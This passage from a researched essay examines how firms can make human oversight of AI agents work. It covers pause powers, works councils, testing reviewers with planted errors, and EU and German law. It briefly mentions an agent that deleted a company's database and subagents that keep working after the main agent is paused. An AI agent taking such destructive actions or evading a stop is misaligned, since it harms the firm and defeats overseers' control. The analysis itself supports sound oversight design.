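The strongest argument against the split is that an audit comes too late for some errors. About five of the 15 errors in the last row are discovered only after the money has been paid. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate acts without approval and the superior can later reverse the decision at a cost. The superior does so only when the loss is larger than that cost, so smaller mistakes stand. If recalling a payment costs €200 in fees and staff time, nobody will recall one that was €150 too high. Some errors, such as deleting a database that has no backup, can't be reversed at all.

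The split still looks best for ordinary payments in a firm with several branches, provided that someone outside the branch must approve any action that can't be undone. A firm with one office and a single finance employee can't do this, and would do better to have that employee review the payments and an outside accountant recheck a sample.

### What makes people use a right to stop

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approving, redirecting and stopping as separate powers. Anna could therefore have the power to reject any payment but not to pause the run. A firm can easily give her a pause button, but it will find it harder to get her to press it at the right moment.

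Suppose pausing all payments for an hour costs the firm €2,000, and letting a faulty run continue would cost €20,000. The firm should want the employee overseeing the agent to pause it whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 10%. If someone can investigate in ten minutes, the pause costs about €330 and the threshold drops to about 1.7%. Pausing only payments to the suspicious supplier would lower it further. A quick response therefore shortens the wait and makes weaker suspicions worth acting on.

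Toyota's assembly lines use this principle. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and workers don't need to be certain before they ask for help.

It is safer to reverse the default for an agent, because an agent can do lasting damage in seconds, while a car can stay on a slow line for another minute without harm. Anna's button should immediately hold the suspicious payments and alert the agent's owner, and the payments should stay on hold if the owner doesn't answer. Otherwise, they would go through whenever the owner was away, such as at lunch.

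Anna also has to believe that she won't suffer for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. If she pauses the agent whenever the chance of a fault is just over 10%, nearly nine in ten of those pauses will be false alarms, even though each was the right decision. A manager who keeps count of the false alarms teaches her to wait until she is certain. Legal protection for employees who object can prevent a dismissal, but it can't do much to stop a manager from showing disapproval each time she pauses the agent.

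Researchers use the term "high-reliability organisations" for organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In a story they often retell, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft already in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched. The next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony on deck, although he had caused the problem.

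The story is a good illustration but weak evidence. Researchers chose these organisations for their safety records, so they can't easily tell which habits produced the safety. A navy can also tolerate diverted aircraft more easily than a finance department can tolerate a late payroll. But rank discourages people from speaking up in offices too. In aviation, a status gap that has this effect is called a steep authority gradient, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the idea as relevant to delegating to AI. Anna faces such a gradient if the agent she wants to pause is the chief executive's favourite project.

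If Anna pauses the agent and the branch manager restarts it within a minute without looking at the payments, Anna will conclude that the button is pointless. Aghion and Tirole describe how a superior can build a reputation for overruling her staff only in important matters. A manager could build a similar reputation for backing pauses by restarting the agent only after recording what she checked and telling Anna what she found. If there was no fault, a two-line reply is enough.

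The button also has to stop everything it appears to stop, including work the agent has passed to other agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) includes delegation to subagents among the long-standing problems of agency that also arise with AI. At One NZ, coordinating agents manage 15 others that analyse network data. If Anna's payments agent has passed a batch to a second agent that deals with the bank, pausing the first may not stop the batch. A drill on a copy of the system can test this. The firm gives the agent a repeated fault, times how long Anna takes to pause it, and counts the payments that still go out afterwards.

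## What works councils and worker directors add

Timing how long an employee takes to pause an AI agent in a drill is also a way of monitoring that employee. In Germany, an employer with a works council will usually need the council's agreement before it can record the employee's result. Employees' legal rights can therefore make oversight harder to measure, even where they also improve it.

German works councils deal with management on matters such as working hours, software and dismissals. In the other form of codetermination, employees of larger companies elect some members of the supervisory board, called worker directors. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that this board appoints and controls the executives, can dismiss them, and makes major decisions. Employees generally elect a third of the board in companies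 with more than 500 staff and half in companies with more than 2,000.

A German workplace has a works council only if its employees take the initiative to elect one, which they may do if it has at least five permanent staff. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker report in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) that 41% of German workers had a council in 2015. The share was 9% in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89% in those with more than 500.

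### The rights that bear on AI agents

Germany's Works Constitution Act refers to AI by name in three provisions, which cover information about planned AI use, outside experts and guidelines for selecting staff (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #17*, 2024). Other provisions apply because of what a system does, whatever technology it uses. The first two columns of the table draw on guides from two law firms, the Freshfields one and Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The last column applies the rights to agents like Anna's.

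| Right | What the employer must do | Possible use for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information on planned AI use (Section 90) | Inform and consult the council during planning, but then decide alone | Ask how much time reviewers will have |
| Outside expert (Section 80) | Pay for an expert, whom the law treats as necessary when the council has to assess AI | Examine how often the agent makes mistakes |
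| Selection guidelines (Section 95) | Get the council's consent | Agree the rules by which an agent ranks applicants |
| Technical monitoring of staff (Section 87) | Get the council's consent | Limit the use of approval logs and planted errors |
| Health and safety (Section 87) | Get the council's consent | Bargain for breaks for people who review all day |

Rights that require the council's consent are much stronger than its other rights. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. Covington warns employers that a council can also ask a labour court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use. A court may also decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system.

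Although the Act refers to equipment "intended" to monitor behaviour or performance, the Federal Labour Court applies the monitoring right to anything objectively capable of doing so, even if the employer never looks at the data. The right almost certainly covers an approval queue that records who released each payment and when.

In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on the limits of this right. An employer had told staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts. The court decided that the works council had no say, because the employer received no data on who used ChatGPT or for what. Freshfields expects the ruling to apply only where the employer has no access to such data. An employer without that access avoids codetermination, but it also can't tell whether anyone checks what ChatGPT writes.

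A council could use these rights to improve review by getting information earlier, binding the firm to human decisions, protecting people who object, and monitoring how management oversees its systems.

### Asking questions before the firm buys the agent

Anna has 20 hours a week for payments that would take 100 hours to check properly. A council that sees these figures in the plan for the agent can ask who will do the other 80 hours. At that stage the firm can still hire someone, choose a different agent or openly decide to leave some payments unchecked. After the launch, managers have a budget to defend and are more likely to treat the same question as a complaint about workload.

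Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) has the best evidence on how often works councils are involved early. They surveyed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025 for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. They also interviewed works council members at 224 of the companies in the first year and 233 in the second.

In 2025, 53% of these councils took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and only 35% in planning it. Councils are therefore least involved in planning, when management decides how much time reviewers will get. The questions covered new technology in general, so the shares for AI agents could be higher or lower.

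| What council members reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management had given them enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| They had enough training opportunities on AI | 42% | 57% |
| The council had done nothing to build AI expertise | 70% | 51% |
| The council had used its right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| They disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
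| Firms with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

Councils learned a lot about AI in a year. The gains in information and training also appear when Krzywdzinski and Wotschack look only at companies they surveyed both times. Even so, most councils at companies using AI still didn't say they had enough information to understand it. Such a council can ask about Anna's 20 hours, but it may not know that the agent is most dangerous when it is confident.

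An outside expert could help with this, but councils rarely use one, and they reported that access to outside advice had worsened. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that the cost of experts may cause some of the disputes over what counts as AI. An employer that calls its agent ordinary automation makes it harder for the council to claim an expert at the firm's expense.

Every company in the survey had a works council, so it can't show the effect of having one. The survey also leaves out companies with fewer than 50 employees and concentrates on industries where AI is most useful. According to Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, about half of councils are regularly involved in new technology, while the other half have to fight for rights they already hold. Companies whose managers share plans early may have listened to their staff even without a council.

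Works councils in large companies can also become involved late. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the general works council at Siemens was still reacting to AI after its introduction in 2023. It also notes that a council can often find out whether a system collects personal data only after the company has bought it. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, a project of the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, proposes a moderated discussion of a system's specification, along with checklists and codetermination plans. It also separates technology that assists people from technology to which they delegate work. Agents belong in the second group, so a council should ask which actions they can take before anyone sees those actions.

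The usual objection to council participation is that it takes too long. In July 2026 Germany's governing coalition said in *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it wants firms to introduce software and updates faster while respecting council rights. It asked unions and employers to propose by mid-October how to do this. In September dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported that employers wanted to restrict and speed up council participation in certain cases. By December the two sides had agreed on a common position on AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). Some of the rights in the table may therefore change.

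Deutsche Telekom has found a faster way to agree on new digital tools with its group works council, without a change in the law. The council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each tool. Now some rules apply to every system, and the council helps write a short profile of each new one. The company and the council negotiate only if the profile reveals a problem. This suits an agent whose instructions change every week much better than negotiating a new agreement each time, provided that raising the agent's payment limit counts as a change.

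### Clauses that require a human decision

A works agreement is a binding contract, so a promise in it is harder to abandon than one in a company's ethics guidelines. In October 2022 Deutsche Telekom and its group works council signed an agreement called the AI Manifesto. Haipeter and colleagues report that it allows only people to draw conclusions that could have legal or similarly serious effects on employees. Employees indirectly affected by a machine's conclusion can ask the people responsible to review it. IBM Germany has had an AI agreement since 2020, and its negotiators also focused on the primacy of human decisions and people's ability to intervene.

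A firm can satisfy a clause like this with nominal review. If an agent ranks 300 applicants and a manager confirms the ranking in a minute, a human has formally made the decision. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, people made every decision, but their overrides didn't prevent discrimination.

The right to request a review is more promising because it brings in someone with information and a motive. If a system overlooks an employee's last two qualifications and the firm turns her down for promotion, she can point out the mistake and has a strong reason to want it corrected. But she has to know that a machine was involved, and the people responsible for the system may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong. The right also covers only decisions about employees, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice can't use it.

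A more useful clause would specify the conditions for real review. For Anna, it might limit proper checks to ten an hour, guarantee access to the original invoice and require the firm to record unchecked payments as unchecked. A council would have good reason to want these terms because they also limit employees' workload.

Agreements on AI are spreading quickly from a low base. The 31 in the 2025 survey amount to about 13% of the councils interviewed. Among companies surveyed in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the increase. The survey counts agreements but doesn't report whether any of them gives a reviewer enough time. Employers and councils that want a template can use Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association, or HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026),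 an annotated model agreement from a research centre in Bochum.

Experience with earlier technology suggests that many agreements will cover procedure more than standards. Haipeter and colleagues describe a union project called Arbeit 2020 ("Work 2020"), which gave works councils outside advisers and up to ten workshops each to prepare for digital technology. Nearly 100 companies took part, and about 20 agreements resulted, which mainly gave councils the right to participate in digital projects.

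### Protection for someone who objects

Findeisen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that works councils change what happens to staff when new technology arrives. They studied German plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched workers at these plants with similar workers elsewhere, in the same industry and occupation, and compared what happened to each group. They did this separately for plants with and without a council, then took the difference:

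link with councils = effect of robots where there is a council − effect of robots where there is none

Findeisen and colleagues found that the arrival of robots made production workers about four percentage points more likely to stay with their employer where there was a works council, but found no such increase where there wasn't. Older workers benefited most, because they found it harder to get another job if they lost theirs.

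Anna might pause the agent more readily if she felt this secure. But the study concerns workers whom a robot might replace, whereas she worries about what happens if she stops a machine her manager likes. In an ordinary dismissal, the employer must hear the council first but can go ahead even if the council objects, though the employer may then have to keep the worker on until a court has decided. Findeisen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the council's power when they describe it as a veto that only a labour court can overrule.

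The protection also mattered only where firms could easily replace workers. Where replacements were hard to find, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their staff. If the same is true of reviewers, a council would help an ordinary finance employee more than a tax specialist who is hard to replace, because the specialist's employer already has a strong reason to keep her.

Job security could also protect someone who approves everything without looking. A council that defends every worker equally would weaken the motive to check, so it would do better to distinguish an honest mistake from a refusal to do the agreed checks.

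The findings on training may matter more for oversight than those on job security. Plants with councils normally trained about 5 percentage points more of their workers. The gap widened to about 15 points around the time the robots arrived, then fell back to about 5. Plants with councils also bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. If a council got Anna trained before the agent started, it would directly improve her skill, which is one of the conditions for real review.

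The evidence that these differences exist is stronger than the evidence that councils caused them. Employees choose whether to elect a council, and those who do may work for unusual employers. Matching workers makes the estimated effect of robots fairly convincing, but some other feature of plants with councils could still explain why the effect was different there.

### A second body that watches management

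A works council can keep asking about an agent after the manager who bought it has lost interest. At Deutsche Telekom, a joint group of experts from management and the council receives the results of system tests. Management also has to tell the council how it plans to evaluate a model's quality in operation and what it will do in an emergency. If a system appears to be breaching the council's agreement with management, the council can demand an unscheduled check from the people responsible.

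A works council would help when Anna rejects the same kind of mistake every week and can't get it fixed herself. She can tell the council, which can ask the agent's owner for an explanation. The owner then has to answer to someone who doesn't report to her.

It is unclear how well this works in practice. Members of Telekom's group works council told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did use it, the cause was often a misunderstanding. A rarely used veto is ambiguous, like a reviewer's low override rate. Managers may be proposing better systems because they know the council could refuse, or the council may be approving profiles it doesn't fully understand. Counting the faults the council found in those profiles would help show which explanation is right.

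The evidence comes from company documents and council members, who naturally view their own agreement favourably. Haipeter and colleagues say that the new rules were still in a learning phase a year after signing and call for more research on how they work. Deutsche Telekom is also unusually well suited to codetermination. Nearly 80% of its employees belong to a union, and the company develops some of its own AI, so the council can influence a system while colleagues are building it. A council has much less influence when its firm buys a finished agent from an outside supplier.

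Although worker directors have less contact with the payments queue than a works council does, they have more access to the people who set its budget. A worker director could tell the supervisory board that reviewers have 72 seconds for each payment, even if the executives would prefer not to raise it. But the board meets only a few times a year and has to cover the whole company.

The best study of worker directors, *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021), uses a change in German law. Smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994 no longer had to give employees a third of board seats, while slightly older ones still did. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of worker directors from most other differences between firms. The study found no effect on wages. Firms with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger, which contradicts the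 fear that shared control drives investment away.

In the 2019 version, Jäger and colleagues add that these firms outsourced less and that profitability showed no clear change. They suggest that board seats may give employees and owners a regular way to communicate. An argument for oversight would depend on better communication, but they offer it as a possible reason for higher investment, and nobody measured whether bad news reached the board sooner. In a later summary, Jäger and colleagues report that the effects on wages were no larger in industries where works councils are more common. This gives no sign that the two forms of codetermination strengthen each other, at least on pay.

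Reviews of the wider research give reason for modest expectations. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer found that codetermination had zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. Findeisen and colleagues quote a 2022 review that calls the effects of works councils "an open research question", because researchers have had few clean comparisons.

These studies measure jobs, pay, training, investment and productivity, but not oversight of AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project may narrow this gap. It will combine company records with new employer surveys to study how German works councils affect which kinds of AI firms adopt and how they use them. The project runs from November 2025 to September 2028 and has not yet listed any results. It will show whether works councils help catch more of an agent's errors only if the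 surveys include questions about errors.

### Customers don't elect the council

Works councils represent employees, but an agent's mistakes often hurt people who are not employees. Telekom's group works council sorts AI systems into five levels by the harm they could do to staff. Systems at the lowest level pose little or no threat to employees' rights and need no special rules. The highest level covers systems that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance and so affect their pay. The council rejects these unless an evaluation shows that such monitoring is technically impossible.

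This scale is reasonable for a body that employees elect, but it would be a poor guide to the agent's overall risk. An agent that overcharges customers who have cancelled their contracts could get the lowest rating, while an AI system that scores employees on how many of those overcharges they catch could get the highest.

Employees' interests sometimes coincide with those of outsiders. A council that wins Anna more time to check payments also protects suppliers, even if it only wanted to reduce stress. Findeisen and colleagues add that councils usually want their firms to succeed, so they have a reason to care about fraud that costs the employer money. The interests of employees and outsiders overlap least when a mistake benefits the firm, as overcharging does. Management and the council then have little reason to look for it, and customers need a regulator, a complaints office or a court.

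### Measuring reviewers without exposing them

The conflict over monitoring is more awkward because a firm needs the disputed data to find out whether review works. Haipeter and colleagues cite studies of wearable devices and digital assistance systems in warehouses and factories, where works councils negotiated limits on using data to control performance. IBM Germany's agreement on IT systems, which became the basis for its AI agreement, rules out monitoring work performance and behaviour.

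In November 2026, the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB objected to Smart Reports, an Anthropic feature that lets companies analyse how their staff use AI (ÖGB 2026). With certain settings, a company can trace the results to individuals. Sebastian Klocker, the federation's digital expert, warned that employers might use such tools to monitor and rate staff even if that isn't the tools' stated purpose.

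The worry is reasonable, because if Anna's employer records how long she spends on each payment, a manager can easily use the data to complain that she works too slowly. But without a record of which errors reached her and which she caught, nobody can tell real review from nominal review. An employer can agree to test only the review process and not individual reviewers, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because if Anna is the only reviewer, the test still measures her performance.

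None of the agreements that Haipeter and colleagues describe provides for testing reviewers with planted errors. At Telekom's highest risk level, the council can accept a system if its design makes it impossible to monitor individuals. A works agreement on testing reviewers could start from that rule and apply it differently to each purpose for which the firm wants the data.

| Why the firm wants the data | What it needs | Possible protection |
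|---|---|---|
| To find out whether review works | The detection rate of a whole team | No names, and no results for small teams |
| To find out who needs training | One reviewer's results over several hundred tests | The reviewer and a trainer see them, but her manager doesn't |
| To investigate suspected fraud | A log of one person's approvals | Access only for a recorded reason, with a council member present |

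Team results are good enough for most purposes. Five reviewers who each get 20 planted errors a week produce 400 results in four weeks, enough to estimate their joint detection rate to within about five percentage points. The firm can then see whether more time or better information helps, without knowing how each reviewer did.

In a very small team, an average can reveal individual results. If Anna knows that she caught 12 of her 20 planted errors, and the firm announces that she and her only colleague caught 20 of 40, she can work out that he caught eight. An average can also hide a serious problem. A team in which four people catch 60% of errors and one catches 10% has the same detection rate as a team in which everyone catches 50%. A firm that sees only the average would probably retrain all five people, even though the problem is that one of them needs help or isn't checking.

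Internal audit could deal with this by storing each reviewer's results under a code number. It would tell management that one reviewer is far below the others, and contact that person itself. The council could inspect the procedure to ensure nobody passes on the names.

A works council could protect reviewers and make their scores more accurate by insisting on a minimum number of tests per score. Suppose all five reviewers really catch half of the errors. If each is tested on 20 errors a week, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them will catch six or fewer in any given week. A manager who acted on weekly scores would regularly reprimand someone for bad luck. The airport evidence suggests a minimum closer to 390 tests.

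The hardest question is whether a reviewer who still performs badly after hundreds of tests and proper training should face any consequence. If the agreement rules out all consequences based on test results, the firm can't pay people for catching planted errors, which was the cheapest way to keep them checking a reliable agent. A compromise would allow a bonus but no penalty, and require the firm to examine the reviewer's workload and the information available to her before judging her effort. Someone who catches very few errors could still be moved to other work at the same pay. The council might accept this because colleagues have to fix the problems a bad reviewer misses.

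Management and the works council can run a trial before they settle every detail. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how the roughly 2,500 employees of IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, tried out AI together in a protected setting before the union made binding agreements. A finance department could run a similar trial in which volunteers review test payments with planted errors on a copy of the system for three months. The firm would delete the individual results at the end. Management would learn roughly how many errors get through, and the council would learn from its own members what the tests are like before voting on them.

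## How national law and institutions change the picture

A German finance department usually needs its works council's agreement before it can test reviewers with planted errors. In Britain or the United States, Anna's employer could usually run the same test without the consent of any employee body. A country can affect her payments queue in three main ways. Its law may require the firm to oversee the agent. The law may also let employees or outsiders contest the agent's decisions or how management uses the agent. Trust between people also varies from place to place, which affects how many decisions managers leave to their subordinates.

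### What the AI Act requires of a deployer

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or judge whether a person can repay a loan. The Act divides the work of oversight between the developer and the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and halt it "in a safe state". The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental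 rights.

These duties cover some of the five conditions for real review much better than others.

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | Whether they see the evidence behind each decision |
| Time | Nothing explicit, though "support" could include it | How many decisions one person may review |
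| Skill | Competence and training | Whether anyone tests it |
| Authority | Power to override and stop the system | What happens to someone who uses it |
| Motive | Awareness that people rely too much on AI | Any reason to act on that awareness |

Knowing that an agent can fail does less to make people check its work than having a motive to check it. The participants in the laboratory study of coding agents had also been warned, and they still missed most of the silent faults.

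Neither article sets a detection rate, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank could therefore assign 1,000 credit decisions a week to a trained employee with full authority to review them, and plausibly claim to comply. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, so firms will want proof of compliance. Training certificates and approval logs are the easiest proof to collect, and a firm can produce both even when review is only nominal.

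Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's decision has less reason to check.

### Why the Act misses most office agents

Anna's agent isn't high-risk under the Act. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. They classify a recruitment agent that ranks candidates as high-risk, but generally not a customer service agent that issues refunds or an ordinary coding agent. The Act's oversight duties would therefore not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, even if the company had been European.

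The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, which makes general-purpose agents hard to classify. If a manager asks an office assistant agent to rank 300 CVs, that one request may make the agent high-risk. Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm that changes a system's purpose like this takes on the developer's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. The firm would have to guarantee a proper stop button in software it didn't write, and the manager may not realise that her request caused this.

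Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that developers and deployers have clearly separate roles. Both assumptions hold less well for agents. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the EU's AI Office had also published no guidance specifically on agents.

Even for recruitment agents, the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed tying the start date to the readiness of the standards,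 but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a developer has sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units of it without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Deployers therefore have a reason to buy before December 2027 and then resist changes. The exemption may not last for an agent, since developers often replace the underlying model. But it is unclear which updates count as significant, and a firm that avoids updates to stay exempt may keep faults that an update would have fixed.

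The new regulation also weakened a rule that does cover Anna. The Act used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. These organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A serious course on the agent's typical errors would satisfy this rule, but a one-hour video might too.

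### When adding a person removes a duty

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

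Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms a reason to put a person in the process. If an agent rejects a job applicant by itself, Article 22 applies. If a manager confirms the rejection, the firm can argue that it doesn't. EU data protection authorities anticipated this argument, and their guidance says that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar test of "meaningful human involvement".

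The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that ranks job applicants, if managers almost always follow its ranking. A court deciding such a case would have to know how the managers review the rankings, and a record of their approvals alone wouldn't be enough.

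Transparency rules create a similar incentive. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that since 2 August 2026 employers have had to label AI-generated publications on matters of public interest unless a person has exercised editorial control. A firm that doesn't want the label can ask an employee to approve the text, but she may sign it off without editing it carefully.

Data protection law also leaves out most of those Anna's agent could harm, because it protects individuals. A limited company paid three weeks late can't use Article 22. The GDPR may change too. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend it was still going through the EU's legislative process, after disagreement delayed a vote.

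### A rule that protects the reviewer

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than the AI Act on time and motive. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns tasks, sets pay and can block a worker's account. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

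The EU's new directive on gig work gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight and to give them the competence, training and authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish these reviewers for doing that job. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, together with workers' representatives.

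These rules cover decisions about platform workers, not payments to suppliers, so they don't protect Anna. If they did, she could argue that 72 seconds per payment shows that her employer hasn't assigned enough people, although the rules don't set a number for "enough". She could also challenge a bad appraisal that followed an unnecessary pause.

Most countries haven't adopted the directive's rules either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as countries that had adopted the rules. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation that day. The fourth country to meet the deadline seems to be Lithuania, judging by the country tags on *Csak négy ország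 tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

Germany was among the countries without a law. In November, Bronowicka and Kocher wrote in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had recently called on the government to present a draft law. Until a country adopts its own law, a reviewer at a private platform generally can't enforce the directive against her employer in court.

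### What Germany's 2026 AI law gives employees

The Bundestag adopted a law to implement the AI Act on 11 June 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) reports that it came into force the day after its publication on 28 July. The law's central part, which sets up the system of supervision, gives works councils no new codetermination right. The German trade union confederation (DGB) had called for new rules on codetermination in February, in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026).

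Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) gives employees somewhere to complain about breaches of the AI Act. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, the main supervisor and central complaints office. The agency must forward complaints to whichever authority is responsible. Complaints about AI that a bank uses in its regulated business, for example, go to BaFin, the financial regulator. The agency must also involve trade unions regularly, alongside business, researchers and civil society, but the law gives none of them a veto.

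The law also sets a fine of up to €50,000 for deployers, except public bodies, that don't explain certain high-risk decisions to the person affected. An applicant whom a recruitment agent ranked last could ask what part the agent played. If the explanation showed that the agent had missed a qualification, the employer could investigate an error that its own reviewer had let through. However, the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so this right may have little effect before December 2027.

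The government must evaluate the new system within 18 months, and again within three years. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) requires the second evaluation to consider the views of unions and employers. That evaluation must also establish whether the authorities apply the AI Act effectively, with little bureaucracy and in a way that favours innovation. The law doesn't require it to measure how many errors human overseers catch.

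Germany's whistleblower law, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), protects people who report certain kinds of breach that they learn about through their work. An agent's mistaken payment to the wrong supplier usually isn't one of these breaches. Pausing the agent also isn't a report, so Anna's main protection is ordinary employment law.

### Trust between headquarters and the plant

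Firms under the same law can still give their staff very different amounts of freedom. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. They measured decentralisation by asking plant managers much the same questions as in the study of factory software described earlier. Firms were most decentralised in the United States and northern Europe, and most centralised in southern Europe and Asia.

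The researchers measured trust with a survey question that asks whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. They matched each firm with the answers from the region where it had its headquarters. Firms from more trusting regions gave their plant managers more freedom, even compared with other firms in the same country. Regions of one country share most of their employment law, so national law is unlikely to explain this difference. But trusting regions may differ in other ways that also affect how firms delegate.

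Comparing subsidiaries of multinationals helps with this problem. Suppose a Swedish firm and a French firm each own a factory in Britain. Both factories face British law and hire British managers, but people in Sweden and France may trust the British to different degrees, and European surveys have measured this trust. Bloom and his co-authors found that a subsidiary had more freedom when people in the parent's country trusted people from the subsidiary's country more.

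Trust between two countries could also grow because their firms work well together, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers therefore looked at the part of trust associated with religious similarity, which business relations can hardly have created, and still found a link between trust and delegation. This is strong evidence by the standards of research on culture, but it assumes that shared religion doesn't affect delegation in other ways, such as by making communication easier.

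Trust could strengthen oversight or weaken it. A head of finance who trusts Anna will let her pause the agent without asking first, and will believe her when she says that something looked wrong. But trust also makes checking seem unnecessary. In the earlier model of formal and real authority, with a subordinate who knows the answer 80% of the time, a superior who believes that their interests agree closely (α = 0.9) chooses a checking effort of 0.28. A less trusting superior, who puts α at 0.6, chooses 0.52, nearly twice as much.

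The study concerned trust in people and does not show that managers in trusting regions also trust software. Its interviews date from 2006, when the plant managers' subordinates were all human. High trust in the reviewer and low trust in the agent might be the most useful combination for overseeing an agent, but the general survey question can't detect it.

### Germany, Sweden, Britain and the United States

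The table compares the position of someone like Anna in four countries. It covers ordinary private firms and omits industry-specific rules except where noted.

| Country | Who outside management can stop or delay an agent | Who has protection when objecting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The works council, where it has a right of consent | Most employees after six months, except in very small firms | Data protection authorities and, for the AI Act, the Federal Network Agency or BaFin |
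| Sweden | Unions can delay important changes, and safety representatives can halt dangerous work | Most employees, because a dismissal needs objective grounds | The data protection and work environment authorities |
| United Kingdom | No employee body in most firms | Most employees after two years, or six months from January 2027 | The data protection regulator and, for banks, financial regulators |
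| United States | A union, if its contract allows it | Mainly people who report specific kinds of wrongdoing | Auditors of listed companies, and some state and city rules |

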